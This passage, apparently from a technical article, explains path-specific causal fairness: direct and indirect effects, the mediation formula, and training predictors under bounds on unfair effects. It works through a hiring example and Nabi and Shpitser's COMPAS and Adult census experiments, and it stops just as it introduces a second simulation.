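# Training Predictive Models Under Path-Specific Causal Fairness Constraints

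## Causal pathways, direct and indirect effects, and constrained training

Banks, courts, hospitals and employers use predictive models, programs fitted to past records, to estimate outcomes such as whether a person will repay a loan, reoffend or do well in a job. These records reflect how people were treated in the past, so a model that fits them closely tends to reproduce old differences between men and women or between racial groups. The field of algorithmic fairness tries to measure and limit this. Much of its early work compared groups directly. For instance, statistical parity requires predictions to be independent of the sensitive attribute, the characteristic (such as sex, race or age) whose influence on predictions someone wants to limit.

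That requirement can be too strict. Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, give the example of a score for the risk of reoffending. Age and race are related to a defendant's number of prior offences, so a score that is independent of age and race cannot use prior offences, even if everyone agrees that it should.

A sensitive attribute can influence an outcome through several pathways. Policymakers, lawyers or the public judge some of these unfair and accept others. Path-specific causal fairness requires a model to keep the influence along the unfair pathways at zero, or within some bound, and allows it to use the rest. Defining "the influence along a pathway" precisely requires some terms from causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with what would happen if something were different.

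### Causal graphs and structural equations

A causal graph has one point for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly affects the second. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Each variable has a structural equation that gives its value as a function of its direct causes and of omitted factors, usually written U. Unlike regression equations, structural equations also give the effects of interventions. If an intervention sets a variable to a new value, the equations for the variables downstream give the consequences, and nothing upstream changes.

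Suppose a firm wants to predict how managers will rate an applicant after a year in the job. Let A be sex (1 for men, 0 for women), M the years of relevant experience, L the score on an entrance test, and Y the managers' rating. With invented numbers, the equations might be

$$M = 2A + U_M, \qquad L = -3A + M + U_L, \qquad Y = A + 1.5M + L + U_Y.$$

In this invented example, being a man adds two years of experience and lowers the test score by three points at equal experience. Managers also give a man one point more than a woman with the same experience and score. M and L are mediators, variables that A affects and that in turn affect Y. Hiring is a natural setting for this kind of model. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2019) uses automated hiring as its guiding example, in which a firm has historical data on job success but only résumés and demographics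 for new applicants.

Four pathways lead from A to Y.

| Pathway | Coefficients | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A → Y | 1 | 1 |
| A → M → Y | 2 × 1.5 | 3 |
| A → M → L → Y | 2 × 1 × 1 | 2 |
| A → L → Y | −3 × 1 | −3 |
| All four together | | 3 |

Along the longest route, switching A from 0 to 1 adds 2 to M, each unit of M adds 1 to L, and each unit of L adds 1 to Y, so the switch adds 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 to Y. In linear models generally, the effect along a path is the product of its coefficients, and the total effect is the sum of the effects along all causal paths (Henckel, Perković and Maathuis, 2019, *Graphical criteria for efficient total effect estimation via adjustment*). This rule goes back to Sewall Wright's path analysis of the 1920s and 1930s, which Judea Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, names as the root of the subject.

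The total effect of 3 points combines a three-point loss for men through the test with a six-point gain through the other routes. A rule based only on the total could not distinguish this firm from one where managers simply gave men three extra points. Deciding which of the four effects a fair predictor should remove requires judgement, and the decision can strongly affect the trained model.

### Potential outcomes and confounders

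The potential outcome Y(a) is the value that Y would take for a given person if A were set to a, whatever A actually is. A female applicant with U_M = 3, U_L = 4 and U_Y = 0 has 3 years of experience, scores 7 on the test and gets a rating of 11.5, so Y(0) = 11.5. If she were a man with the same omitted factors, the equations would give 5 years, a score of 6 and a rating of 14.5, so Y(1) = 14.5. The difference is again the total effect of 3. Real data never contain both numbers for the same person, so researchers can only hope to estimate an average, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E stands for the mean over the population.

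Even the average takes care, because the observed gap between two groups need not be an effect. A confounder is a variable that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, and it can create a gap where there is no effect or hide an effect that is there. Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, construct a case of the second kind, about discrimination against people with criminal convictions. In their invented data 99% of men and 1% of women have a conviction, and the employer prefers men:

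| | Hiring rate with a conviction | Hiring rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 6% | 20% |
| Women | 1% | 5% |
| Everyone, as observed | 5.95% | 5.15% |
| Everyone, if convictions were assigned at random | 3.5% | 12.5% |

Averaging the hiring rates for men and women with equal weights, as a randomised trial would, shows that a conviction cuts the chance of being hired by more than two thirds. In the raw comparison, a conviction looks harmless or even slightly helpful, because nearly everyone with a conviction is a man and the employer prefers men. Nabi and Shpitser conclude that criteria based on association alone can miss discrimination that anyone would recognise. Their adjustment for sex works here because sex is the only confounder and the data record it. This adjustment would not be possible with an unrecorded confounder.

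### Natural direct and indirect effects

The total effect mixes all routes. To separate them, one needs a potential outcome in which A takes one value for some purposes and another value for others. This is the nested counterfactual Y(a, M(a′)): the outcome if A were set to a, while the mediator M took whatever value it would have had if A had been a′. With a = 1 and a′ = 0, it describes someone whom managers treat as a man but who has the experience and test score she would have had as a woman. (In the hiring example M here stands for both mediators, experience and test score.)

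Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, used this device to define the effects on which path-specific fairness rests. The natural direct effect, or NDE, is

$$\mathrm{NDE} = E[Y(1, M(0))] - E[Y(0)],$$

the average change in the outcome when A switches but each person's mediators stay where they would have been without the switch. For the female applicant above, experience stays at 3 and the score at 7, the rating rises from 11.5 to 12.5, and the direct effect is 1. The natural indirect effect, or NIE, keeps A at 0 in the equation for Y and lets the mediators change as though A had switched:

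$$\mathrm{NIE} = E[Y(0, M(1))] - E[Y(0)].$$

Now she has 5 years of experience and a score of 6, is still treated as a woman, and gets 13.5. The indirect effect is 2, the sum of the effects along the three mediated pathways (3 + 2 − 3).

Pearl treated the definition of a direct effect as a literal translation of a legal test for discrimination. He quoted Carson v. Bethlehem Steel, a 1996 ruling in which a US appeals court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race or sex and all else been equal. An employer can remove the direct effect by making hiring decisions without regard to sex, but only changes in education or training can affect the indirect effect. Knowing which effect is larger therefore helps in deciding where to spend money.

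The word "natural" distinguishes this effect from the controlled direct effect, which fixes the mediator at the same value for everyone. In Pearl's example, a patient takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and the drug works only together with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because it keeps the patient's aspirin intake at its level without the drug, which is none. If the patient is instead given a fixed dose of aspirin, the drug works, so the controlled direct effect is not zero. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland had defined the idea before Pearl's paper, in 1992, as a "pure" direct effect. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) credits the new name to Pearl, who wanted to stress that the mediator keeps its natural variation from person to person.

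Papers differ in how they define the indirect effect. Nabi and Shpitser use E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, M(0))], which ensures that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. Pearl's definition does not guarantee this. The two definitions agree in a linear model without interactions, and both give 2 in the hiring example. They differ when the mediator's effect depends on A, as a numerical example below shows.

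### Path-specific effects

With two mediators, the division into direct and indirect effects is too coarse. The firm may accept experience as a reason for a higher rating but object to the test, perhaps because the test has little to do with the job. It then needs the combined effect along A → Y and A → L → Y, excluding every pathway through M. The path-specific effect (PSE) generalises the nested counterfactual to any chosen set of pathways. Variables respond to A = 1 along the chosen pathways and to A = 0 along all the others, and the PSE is the average difference between the resulting outcome and Y(0).

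Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, build this up one variable at a time. Each structural equation receives the switched version of a cause if the arrow from that cause lies on a chosen pathway, and the baseline version if it does not. For the selection just described, the rule produces

$$\mathrm{PSE} = E[\,Y(1, M(0), L(1, M(0)))\,] - E[Y(0)].$$

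Experience takes the value it would have if the applicant were a woman, both in the rating and in the test score. The test score is otherwise computed as if she were a man. The applicant above keeps 3 years of experience, her test score falls from 7 to 4, and her rating becomes 1 + 4.5 + 4 = 9.5. This is 2 points below 11.5, which matches the effect calculated from the table of pathways, 1 − 3 = −2.

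Pearl's 2001 paper already contained the general definition of path-specific effects, which Pearl described as switching paths off, where older methods had held variables fixed. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, developed it with a medical example. The AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia and severe headaches, for which patients take antibiotics and painkillers. All of these affect survival directly except the headaches, which affect it only through the painkillers. A doctor might want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only as much antibiotic as they would have taken without AZT. Answering this requires keeping the arrow from antibiotics to survival at its no-AZT level while the other arrows work as usual, so the effect is neither the direct effect nor the whole indirect effect. Avin and colleagues also found which selections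 of arrows allow the effect to be computed from experiments. The effect in the antibiotics question cannot be computed this way, but the effect in the same question about painkillers can.

### The mediation formula

A nested counterfactual describes something that never happens to anyone. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, calls such terms "cross-world", since they combine the outcome from one hypothetical world with the mediator from another. Under suitable assumptions, chiefly that no unrecorded confounders are at work, one can nevertheless compute the average from ordinary records. With C for background variables such as age, which A does not affect, the mediation formula is

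$$\mathrm{NDE} = \sum_{c,m} \big( E[Y \mid A{=}1, m, c] - E[Y \mid A{=}0, m, c] \big)\; p(m \mid A{=}0, c)\; p(c).$$

The bracket is the gap in mean outcomes between men and women with the same background and the same value of the mediator. The factor p(m | A=0, c) weights that gap by how common this mediator value is among women of that background. Using the women's distribution keeps the mediator where it would be without the switch. The last factor, p(c), weights each background by its share of the population. For the indirect effect, the outcome model stays at A = 0 and the mediator's distribution changes from the women's to the men's.

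$$\mathrm{NIE} = \sum_{c,m} E[Y \mid A{=}0, m, c]\; \big( p(m \mid A{=}1, c) - p(m \mid A{=}0, c) \big)\; p(c).$$

Pearl's 2014 article works through a case with no background variables. A training programme raises the share of students who do more than three hours of homework a week from 40% to 75%. Among students in the programme, 80% of those who do the homework pass the exam, against 40% of those who do not. Outside the programme the figures are 30% and 20%. The direct effect is then

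(0.40 − 0.20) × 0.60 + (0.80 − 0.30) × 0.40 = 0.32,

and the indirect effect is (0.30 − 0.20) × (0.75 − 0.40) = 0.035. But the programme raises the pass rate from 24% to 70%, a total effect of 0.46. About 0.105 is missing from the sum, and it comes from the interaction: homework is worth 40 percentage points inside the programme and only 10 outside it. Under Nabi and Shpitser's definition the indirect effect would absorb this remainder and come to 0.14, four times Pearl's figure. So a bound of, say, 0.05 on "the indirect effect" would pass or fail the same data depending on whose definition the bound refers to.

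The example also shows why multiplying coefficients does not work outside linear models. Pearl (2011), in *The Causal Mediation Formula*, describes an outcome that requires both the cause and the mediator. The cause has no effect when the mediator is zero and a large effect when the mediator is high, so no single coefficient describes both cases.

For other selections of pathways the same recipe applies, with each mediator drawn from the distribution that its own pathway calls for. The effect along A → Y and A → L → Y needs this average:

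$$\sum_{x,m,l} E[Y \mid A{=}1, m, l, x]\; p(l \mid A{=}1, m, x)\; p(m \mid A{=}0, x)\; p(x),$$

where x again stands for background variables. The outcome and the test score use the men's models, and experience uses the women's. Some selections admit no such formula. The effect along A → M → Y alone would need M to respond to both values of A at once, and only the assumption of linear equations makes the 3 in the table computable.

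### Imposing the bound during training

Methods for making a model fairer differ in when they intervene. Pre-processing changes the training data before fitting, for example by reweighting or resampling the records. Post-processing changes the fitted model's outputs but not the model. In-processing builds the fairness requirement into the fitting, as a constraint or an added penalty. The review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that researchers regard in-processing as powerful for this reason, and lists its drawbacks: it can take a lot of computation, it is specific to the type of model, and it is harder to add to an existing system because it requires modifying the model.

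For path-specific fairness, in-processing means solving a constrained optimisation problem. Write f for a candidate predictor, Z for its inputs (here A, M, L and any background variables), and ℓ for a loss function that measures how far a prediction lies from the recorded outcome, such as the squared error. The problem is

$$\min_f \; E[\,\ell(Y, f(Z))\,] \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\mathrm{PSE}(f)| \le \varepsilon .$$

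PSE(f) is the effect of A on the prediction along the pathways judged unfair, and ε is the largest effect allowed. With ε = 0, the effect must be zero. If ε is large enough, the constraint changes nothing, and the solution is the unconstrained predictor, which minimises error without regard to fairness. Nabi and Benkeser pose the problem in this general form but concentrate on ε = 0. Nabi and Shpitser had earlier posed it as a maximum likelihood problem, choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable among those that keep an estimate of the PSE between a lower and an upper limit.

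The predictor alone is not enough to evaluate the constraint. Computing PSE(f) also requires knowing how A changes the mediators, which takes nuisance models, auxiliary models of how experience or test scores depend on sex. Errors in these models carry over into the constraint.

### The effect on the outcome and the effect on the prediction

The sensitive attribute affects both the recorded outcome Y and the prediction Ŷ, but training can change only its effect on Ŷ, which depends on the choice of predictor. Edström and colleagues separate the two effects by using one causal model for the process that generated the data and another for the algorithm that produces predictions. They measure influence along a path by multiplying the derivatives along it (the rate at which each variable responds to the one before), so the influence is zero if any derivative is zero. In a linear model, the derivatives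 are the coefficients.

In the hiring example, let the predictor be linear:

$$\hat{Y} = b_0 + b_A A + b_M M + b_L L .$$

The effects of A on the prediction along the four pathways are b_A, 2b_M, 2b_L and −3b_L. The numbers 2, 1 and −3 (how sex affects experience, how experience affects the score, and how sex affects the score) describe the applicants, and this predictor leaves them unchanged. Training sets only the b's. With plenty of data, an unconstrained least-squares fit recovers 1, 1.5 and 1, so the predictor reproduces all four effects, including the unfair ones.

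The simplest remedy is to leave A out of the inputs, which researchers call fairness through unawareness. This removes the direct effect of A on the prediction, because A can then affect the prediction only through the other inputs. Nabi and Shpitser point out that in a linear regression, requiring the natural direct effect to be zero is equivalent to dropping A. However, A can still affect the prediction through the mediators. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes this problem in hiring, where removing sex and ethnicity from résumés leaves details such as the applicant's address, which carry much of the same information. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, also rejects the remedy as naive because of such proxies.

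A result on the COMPAS data is consistent with this, although it seems at first to contradict it. The data are records of defendants in Florida whom a commercial tool had scored for their risk of reoffending. Nabi and Shpitser predicted a two-valued version of the score from prior convictions and demographic variables, without race, and still reported a natural direct effect of race of 2.1 on the odds-ratio scale, where 1 means no effect. This is an effect on a modelled outcome, not on the fitted score, which is computed without race. They calculated it in a model where the outcome may still depend on race among defendants with the same record, and where only the average over race has to match the race-blind score. A reader who takes it for an effect on the prediction will conclude that dropping race does even less than it does.

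Dropping A also affects the other pathways, because the firm has to refit the model and the remaining coefficients shift to make up for the missing variable. *Fair Clustering* (2023) describes this for supervised learning in general, where part of the direct bias passes into the prediction through mediators correlated with the sensitive attribute. In the hiring example, if half the applicants are men and the omitted factors are independent with variance 1, a least-squares regression of Y on M and L alone gives b_M ≈ 1.79 and b_L ≈ 0.82 instead of 1.5 and 1.

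| Effect of A on the prediction | A among the inputs | A left out |
|---|---|---|
| A → Ŷ | 1 | 0 |
| A → M → Ŷ | 3 | 3.59 |
| A → M → L → Ŷ | 2 | 1.65 |
| A → L → Ŷ | −3 | −2.47 |
| Total | 3 | 2.76 |

Removing the direct effect of 1 by leaving sex out of the inputs lowers the total effect by only 0.24. The other 0.76 returns through the mediators, because experience and test score together explain about 76% of the variance in sex and so act as a proxy for it in the regression. If the firm objects only to the direct pathway, this removes the unfair effect, though the model now gives men more credit for their experience than it is worth. If the firm also objects to the pathway through the test, leaving sex out moves the unfair effect along A → Ŷ and A → L → Ŷ further from zero, from −2 to −2.47.

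## The view that the average unfair effect should be bounded while the model is fitted

If leaving out the sensitive attribute can push an unfair effect further from zero, a firm needs another way to control that effect. In 2018 Nabi and Shpitser proposed bounding the effect and fitting the model subject to that bound.

Nabi and Shpitser base their case on a definition of discrimination that is meant to match human intuition. They reject any definition that gives a plainly wrong answer in a clear example. In their view, people object to the influence of sex or race when it runs along certain pathways, which depend on the setting. For example, a fitness test may be a good reason to reject an applicant for construction work but not for accounting, so the pathway from sex through the test to the hiring decision would be discriminatory only for the accounting job. They therefore define discrimination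 as a path-specific effect along the pathways that people find objectionable in the given setting.

### Two parallel proposals

Two other groups were working on similar ideas. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, label variables instead of pathways. A resolving variable is one that the sensitive attribute influences in a way people accept, such as an applicant's choice of department in university admissions. A proxy is one that should not affect the prediction, such as a name. They then constrain the predictor's coefficients. Suppose that A affects a proxy P, that both affect a feature X, and that the predictor is linear:

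$$\hat Y = b_P P + b_X X, \qquad X = \beta P + \gamma A + U_X, \qquad P = \delta A + U_P.$$

If an intervention sets P to the value p, the prediction contains the term (b_P + b_X β)p. The proxy has no overall influence if b_P = −b_X β, because its direct effect on the prediction then cancels its effect through X. Kilbertus and colleagues considered judging every pathway separately, but thought it tedious in practice and expected their two labels to cover most cases.

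Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, define discrimination by path-specific effects, but they alter the data before training. They measure the direct effect of A on a decision, and the effect through attributes whose use is unjustified, such as the postcode in a loan application. Either counts as discrimination if it exceeds a threshold of 0.05, which they take from British sex discrimination law of 1975. They then use quadratic programming to find the smallest change to the data's distribution that brings both effects below the threshold, changing only how the decision depends on its causes. They generate new training data from the modified distribution.

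Nabi and Shpitser agree with this definition but dispute the method. It works directly on tables of probabilities, which become unmanageable with many variables, and it deletes arrows from the causal graph when the data cannot determine an effect. They also warn that cleaning the training data does not guarantee fair predictions for new cases, which still come from the uncleaned population.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments support the warning for an older technique. In the Adult census data, which record people's incomes, they found an effect of sex through marital status of 0.175. The older technique reduced this to 0.050 in the training data, but a classifier trained on those data still showed an effect of 0.167. Their own method reduced the effect to 0.049 in the training data and 0.041 in the predictions. It changes only the decision rule, so the other attributes of new cases keep the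 same distribution.

### The fair world and the constrained likelihood

Nabi and Shpitser describe their own method as moving from one distribution to another. Let p be the distribution that generated the data, unfair effects included. They look for a distribution p* that satisfies the bound and otherwise differs from p as little as possible. They call p* a "fair world", and compare it to the hypothetical randomised trials on which causal inference relies: in both cases the analyst wants conclusions about a world that did not produce the data. Formally,

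$$p^* = \arg\min_q\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varepsilon_l \le \mathrm{PSE}(q) \le \varepsilon_u .$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far q lies from p:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = E_p[\log p] - E_p[\log q].$$

The first term is the same for every q, so the closest q is the one that makes data from p most probable on average. With a finite sample this becomes maximum likelihood with a constraint,

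$$\hat\alpha = \arg\max_\alpha\; \mathcal{L}(\text{data};\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varepsilon_l \le \hat g(\alpha) \le \varepsilon_u ,$$

where α stands for the parameters of all the fitted models and ĝ(α) is the estimate of the unfair effect that they imply.

The user chooses the limits ε_l and ε_u according to how much discrimination they will tolerate. Nabi and Shpitser think the most relevant choice in practice is to remove the effect entirely, which means setting both limits to 0 for a difference in means or 1 for an odds ratio. (The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen.) They also suggest representing affirmative action by choosing pathways that ought to count, such as those through academic merit, and setting a lower limit that makes the effect along them larger than it is in the data.

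Sometimes the constraint is simple. In a linear regression of Y on A, M and background variables C, the natural direct effect is the coefficient of A, so a bound on the effect is a bound on one number. Something similar holds for a two-valued outcome with a logistic model

$$\log\frac{P(Y{=}1)}{P(Y{=}0)} = \theta_0 + \theta_a A + \theta_m M + \theta_c C$$

and a continuous mediator that follows a linear model. Under some further assumptions, the direct effect on the odds-ratio scale is approximately exp(θ_a). Keeping it between 0.95 and 1.05 then means keeping θ_a between about −0.051 and 0.049, which standard software can do.

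Effects that pass through mediators are harder to bound. If the hiring firm objects to both A → Y and A → L → Y, it has to bound β_A + β_L γ_A, where β_A and β_L are the coefficients of sex and the test score in the model for ratings, and γ_A is the coefficient of sex in the model for test scores. The constraint contains a product of parameters from two models, and the optimiser has to adjust both.

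Nabi and Shpitser also wanted to use flexible models that have no such coefficients, so they chose BART, a Bayesian method that adds up many small regression trees. BART draws a long series of tree collections, replacing one tree at a time while holding the others fixed, and the series as a whole represents the models that fit the data well. Nabi and Shpitser modified BART to compute the unfair effect at each draw and reject the draw if the effect is outside the limits. By a known result about this kind of sampler, the accepted draws come from the distribution that the constraint defines. The user needs only a way to compute the effect, not a formula for the constraint, but many rejections can make the procedure slow.

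### Averaging for new cases

The fitted model describes a fair world with distribution p*, but new applicants come from the actual distribution, p. If the constraint has changed the model for test scores, an applicant's real score is not a draw from the fair world's distribution of scores. The bound on the average unfair effect holds under p*, so it is not guaranteed to hold for real applicants.

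Nabi and Shpitser deal with this by dividing the variables into two groups. W contains those whose distribution the constraint leaves alone, and V those whose models it changes. They keep a new applicant's values of W. They do not know what values of V the same person would have had in the fair world, so they average over all possible values:

$$\hat Y = E^*[\,Y \mid W\,] = \sum_v E^*[\,Y \mid v, W\,]\; p^*(v \mid W).$$

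This discards what the firm knows about the applicant's V. They consider that unavoidable because they think using the information as effectively as possible is itself discriminatory. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, object to losing this information and correct each person's mediators instead.

The loss can be severe. Suppose the hiring firm estimates its unfair effect by plugging fitted models for ratings, experience and test scores into the formula for the effect. The constraint then involves all three models, so the firm has to average over both mediators. The invented example has no background variables, which leaves sex as the only input to a predictor built to remove the direct effect of sex. Every woman gets one prediction and every man another, whatever their experience or test scores. In the fair world the gap between the two predictions arises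 through experience, which the firm accepts. But a man with no experience gets the same credit as the average man, because he is a man.

Other estimators constrain other models and so leave different variables in W. If the constraint can change more models, the fair world can be closer to the actual one, but the predictor has to ignore more of the information about each person.

In *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019) extend the method from predictions to decisions, such as whether a child-protection hotline should send a caseworker. Because the agency cannot control how its decisions turn out, they constrain only the models for the sensitive attribute and the mediators, not the outcome model. They prove that the unfair effects in the resulting fair world stay at zero whatever decision rule the agency adopts. In exchange, the rule cannot use anyone's actual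 race or mediators. It must either average over them or replace them with random draws from the fair-world models.

In a synthetic two-stage problem, the constraint lowered the mean outcome from 7.2 to 6.1 with one learning method and from 7.6 to 6.3 with another. The constrained rules still did better than the decisions in the original data, which had a mean outcome of 4.8.

### The COMPAS experiment

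The COMPAS data include a commercial risk score and whether each defendant reoffended within two years. Nabi and Shpitser predicted reoffending for Black and white defendants, with race as A, prior convictions as the mediator, and age and sex as background variables. For illustration, they accepted the pathway through prior convictions and treated only the direct pathway as unfair.

In the unconstrained tree model, the natural direct effect was an odds ratio of 1.3, meaning that the odds of reoffending would be 1.3 times as high if defendants were Black instead of white and kept the prior convictions they would have had as white defendants. Nabi and Shpitser restricted the effect to between 0.95 and 1.05 and compared accuracy on test data.

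| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 67.8% |
| Constrained | 66.4% |
| Race left out | 64.0% |

The bound lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, while leaving out race lowered it by 3.8. Nabi and Shpitser explain the difference by noting that race is informative and the constrained model can still use it. But Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* that an average unfair effect of zero allows large positive effects for some people and large negative ones for others. The constrained model could raise the predicted risk of Black defendants with one kind of record and lower it for those with another, as long as the two effects roughly cancel. Some of its 2.4-point advantage over the race-blind model could come from this.

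The accuracies are also single figures without margins of error. A later analysis of the same data, *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024), found that removing the direct effect of race made a negligible difference to how well a predictor ranks defendants by risk, while removing the indirect effect lowered the ranking measure by about 12%. These results fit the small loss of accuracy from the bound better than the large loss from dropping race.

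The experiment does not test averaging, because its predictions could use each defendant's actual convictions. Nabi and Shpitser treated race as randomly assigned, so they needed only the outcome model to estimate the direct effect, and the constraint changed only that model.

### What the figure of 2.1 measures

Nabi and Shpitser obtained the direct effect of 2.1 mentioned earlier when they tried to find out whether the commercial tool itself discriminates. Its maker, Northpointe, kept the formula secret, so they substituted their race-blind model of the score, fitted with BART.

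They describe 2.1 as an effect on the odds of recidivism, but it is probably the effect on the score that the tool gave each defendant. They had just estimated the effect on actual reoffending at 1.3. The figure can't be an effect on the race-blind model's predictions either, because race has no direct effect on them.

The constraint they used supports this reading. It fixes only the average over race:

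$$\sum_a p(Y \mid a, M, C)\; p(a \mid M, C) = \tilde p(Y \mid M, C),$$

where Y is a high score and p̃ is the race-blind model. Take a group of defendants with the same age, sex and record, half of them Black, to whom p̃ gives a 50% chance of a high score. The equation holds if the chance is 50% for both races, an odds ratio of 1. It also holds if the chance is 60% for Black defendants and 40% for white ones, an odds ratio of 2.25. The race-blind model cannot decide between these, so the 2.1 must reflect how the recorded scores differ between Black and white defendants with similar records.

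Claim 2.1 is plausible as a statement about the recorded scores. *Algorithmic Bias in Recidivism Prediction* (2019) matched Black defendants with comparable white defendants in the data on violent reoffending. In the best match, the odds that COMPAS would predict reoffending were 1.87 times as high for Black defendants, although some other matching methods gave no statistically significant difference. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) also finds racial bias in COMPAS, using three causal methods.

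However, a "direct" effect in these analyses includes every route that the causal graph leaves out. The tool also used information that the graph omits, such as family history and social status, and race may affect the score through those. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) suggests that the apparent direct effect of race on reoffending itself may likewise run through the defendant's neighbourhood. Nabi and Shpitser's conclusion that Northpointe's model is probably "severely discriminatory" follows only if the omitted routes are also unfair.

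### The Adult experiment

The second experiment used the Adult data, which covers 48,842 people. Nabi and Shpitser imagined a bank that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year to find reliable borrowers. They objected to the direct pathway from sex to income and to every pathway that goes first from sex to marital status, including those that continue through education or work. They accepted the other pathways, such as an effect of sex on occupation that does not involve marriage.

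Without a constraint, the unfair effect was 3.16, meaning that a woman's odds of a high income would be more than three times as high if she were a man and had the marital status she would have had as a man. With logistic and linear models, this effect has a closed form, the exponential of a sum of products of coefficients, and a general-purpose optimiser could keep it between 0.95 and 1.05. The constraint reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%. Dropping sex from the inputs instead left accuracy at 82%, but Nabi and Shpitser reject this because it does not remove discrimination as they define it.

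The ten-point loss is much larger than the loss on COMPAS, and averaging probably accounts for most of it. The constrained predictor uses only sex, age and nationality, while the unconstrained one also uses marital status, education, occupation, working hours and type of employer. About 76% of the people in the full data set earn $50,000 or less, so predicting a low income for everyone would have been more accurate than the constrained model.

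Zhang and colleagues' classifiers, which could use each person's own attributes, reached 80.5% accuracy on the same census data with an effect through marital status of about 0.04. The two studies used different graphs, scales and thresholds, so the comparison is rough, but it also suggests that a bank could remove most of the unfair effect while losing far less than ten percentage points of accuracy.

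### Making the effect a single parameter

In *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2022), Nabi and colleagues tried to fix two weaknesses of the 2018 method. First, the optimisation is hard. The likelihood can have many local peaks, the constraint is a complicated function of the parameters, and the software does not always find a good solution. Second, the method wastes information because it never lets the distribution of the background variables change.

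Their answer to the first is to rewrite the likelihood so that the unfair effect is one of its parameters. Take the direct effect with one mediator, and let φ(a) = E[Y(a, M(0))] be the mean outcome when A is set to a and the mediator stays at its baseline. If A has two values, any function of it can be written as w₀ + w_a A. The slope w_a is φ(1) − φ(0), which is the natural direct effect. The outcome regression then takes the form

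$$E[Y \mid A, M, C] = f(A,M,C) - \sum_{c,m} f(A,m,c)\,p(m \mid A{=}0,c)\,p(c) + w_0 + w_a A .$$

Here f is the difference between the regression at the given M and C and its value when both are zero. The sum subtracts the average of f over baseline mediators and backgrounds. The first two terms therefore add nothing to φ, so w_a is the whole direct effect. Setting w_a to zero removes that effect, and ordinary maximum likelihood software can estimate the rest of the model. Nabi and colleagues prove that the same rewriting works for any set of unfair pathways that includes the direct one, provided the effect can be computed from the data's distribution.

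For the hiring firm that objects to A → Y and A → L → Y, w_a is −2. If the coefficients of experience and the test score stayed at 1.5 and 1, setting w_a to zero would change the predictor from A + 1.5M + L to 3A + 1.5M + L, apart from the constant. Men now receive three points for being men, which offset the three they lose through the test. The combined unfair effect is zero because two effects of equal size cancel, and the direct one is larger than before. (In practice the fit would also shift the other two coefficients.)

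### Reweighting the background variables

Their second remedy follows from a theorem about the fair world: if the constraint may change a larger part of the distribution, the closest fair world is at least as close to the actual one. The reason is simply that the larger set of candidate distributions contains the smaller. Nabi and colleagues therefore let the distribution of background variables change too. There are usually too many such variables to model it with a formula, so they use empirical likelihood, a technique that gives each person i in the data a weight p_i, where ordinary estimation gives everyone 1/n. They solve

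$$\max_{p_i,\,\alpha}\; \prod_i p_i\; p(Y_i, M_i, A_i \mid C_i; \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i p_i = 1, \quad \sum_i p_i\, m(C_i;\alpha) = 0,$$

where m(c; α) is the direct effect among people with background c. For given α the best weights are

$$p_i = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{1 + \lambda\, m(C_i;\alpha)},$$

with λ chosen to make the weighted effect zero. Suppose half the applicants have a background for which the effect is +4 and half have one for which it is −1, so that the average is 1.5. The weights change the shares from 50% and 50% to 20% and 80%, and the average becomes 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0, even if the predictor stays exactly as it was. In general the method changes both the weights and the model.

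They call this a hybrid likelihood because it combines free weights for the background variables with ordinary parametric models for everything else. They also change the setting so that the firm trains on past employees and current applicants together and treats the applicants' future ratings as missing data. This requires that applicants come from the same population as past employees. The firm then predicts from each applicant's actual attributes, without averaging, but it has to retrain whenever a new applicant arrives.

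### The simulations

To test this, Nabi and colleagues generated 5,000 records with a two-valued A and M, a single background variable C, and a continuous outcome that was missing for 20% of the records. The noise in the outcome had variance 1, so no predictor can have an expected mean squared error below 1. The true direct effect was about 2.2, and they restricted it to between −0.05 and 0.05. They averaged all results over 100 repetitions.

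Their first simulation applied the 2018 method with four different estimators of the direct effect.

| Estimator | Models it constrains | Inputs left for prediction | KL divergence from the actual world | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unconstrained) | none | A, M, C | 0.000 | 1.002 |
| Plug-in formula | outcome, mediator | A, C | 0.395 | 3.459 |
| Inverse probability weighting | A, mediator | C | 0.101 | 5.009 |
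| Mixed | A, outcome | M, C | 0.240 | 2.795 |
| Augmented weighting | all three | C | 0.082 | 4.867 |

All four estimators estimate the same effect, but their prediction error ranges from 2.8 to 5.0, depending mainly on which variables the predictor may still use. The augmented estimator gives the fair world closest to the actual one but nearly the worst predictions, because the firm can use only background to make them. Closeness to the actual distribution, which is how Nabi and Shpitser define the best fair world, is therefore a poor guide to accuracy when predictions are averaged over the variables the predictor can't use.

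The second simulation used the plug-in formula and added the new methods.

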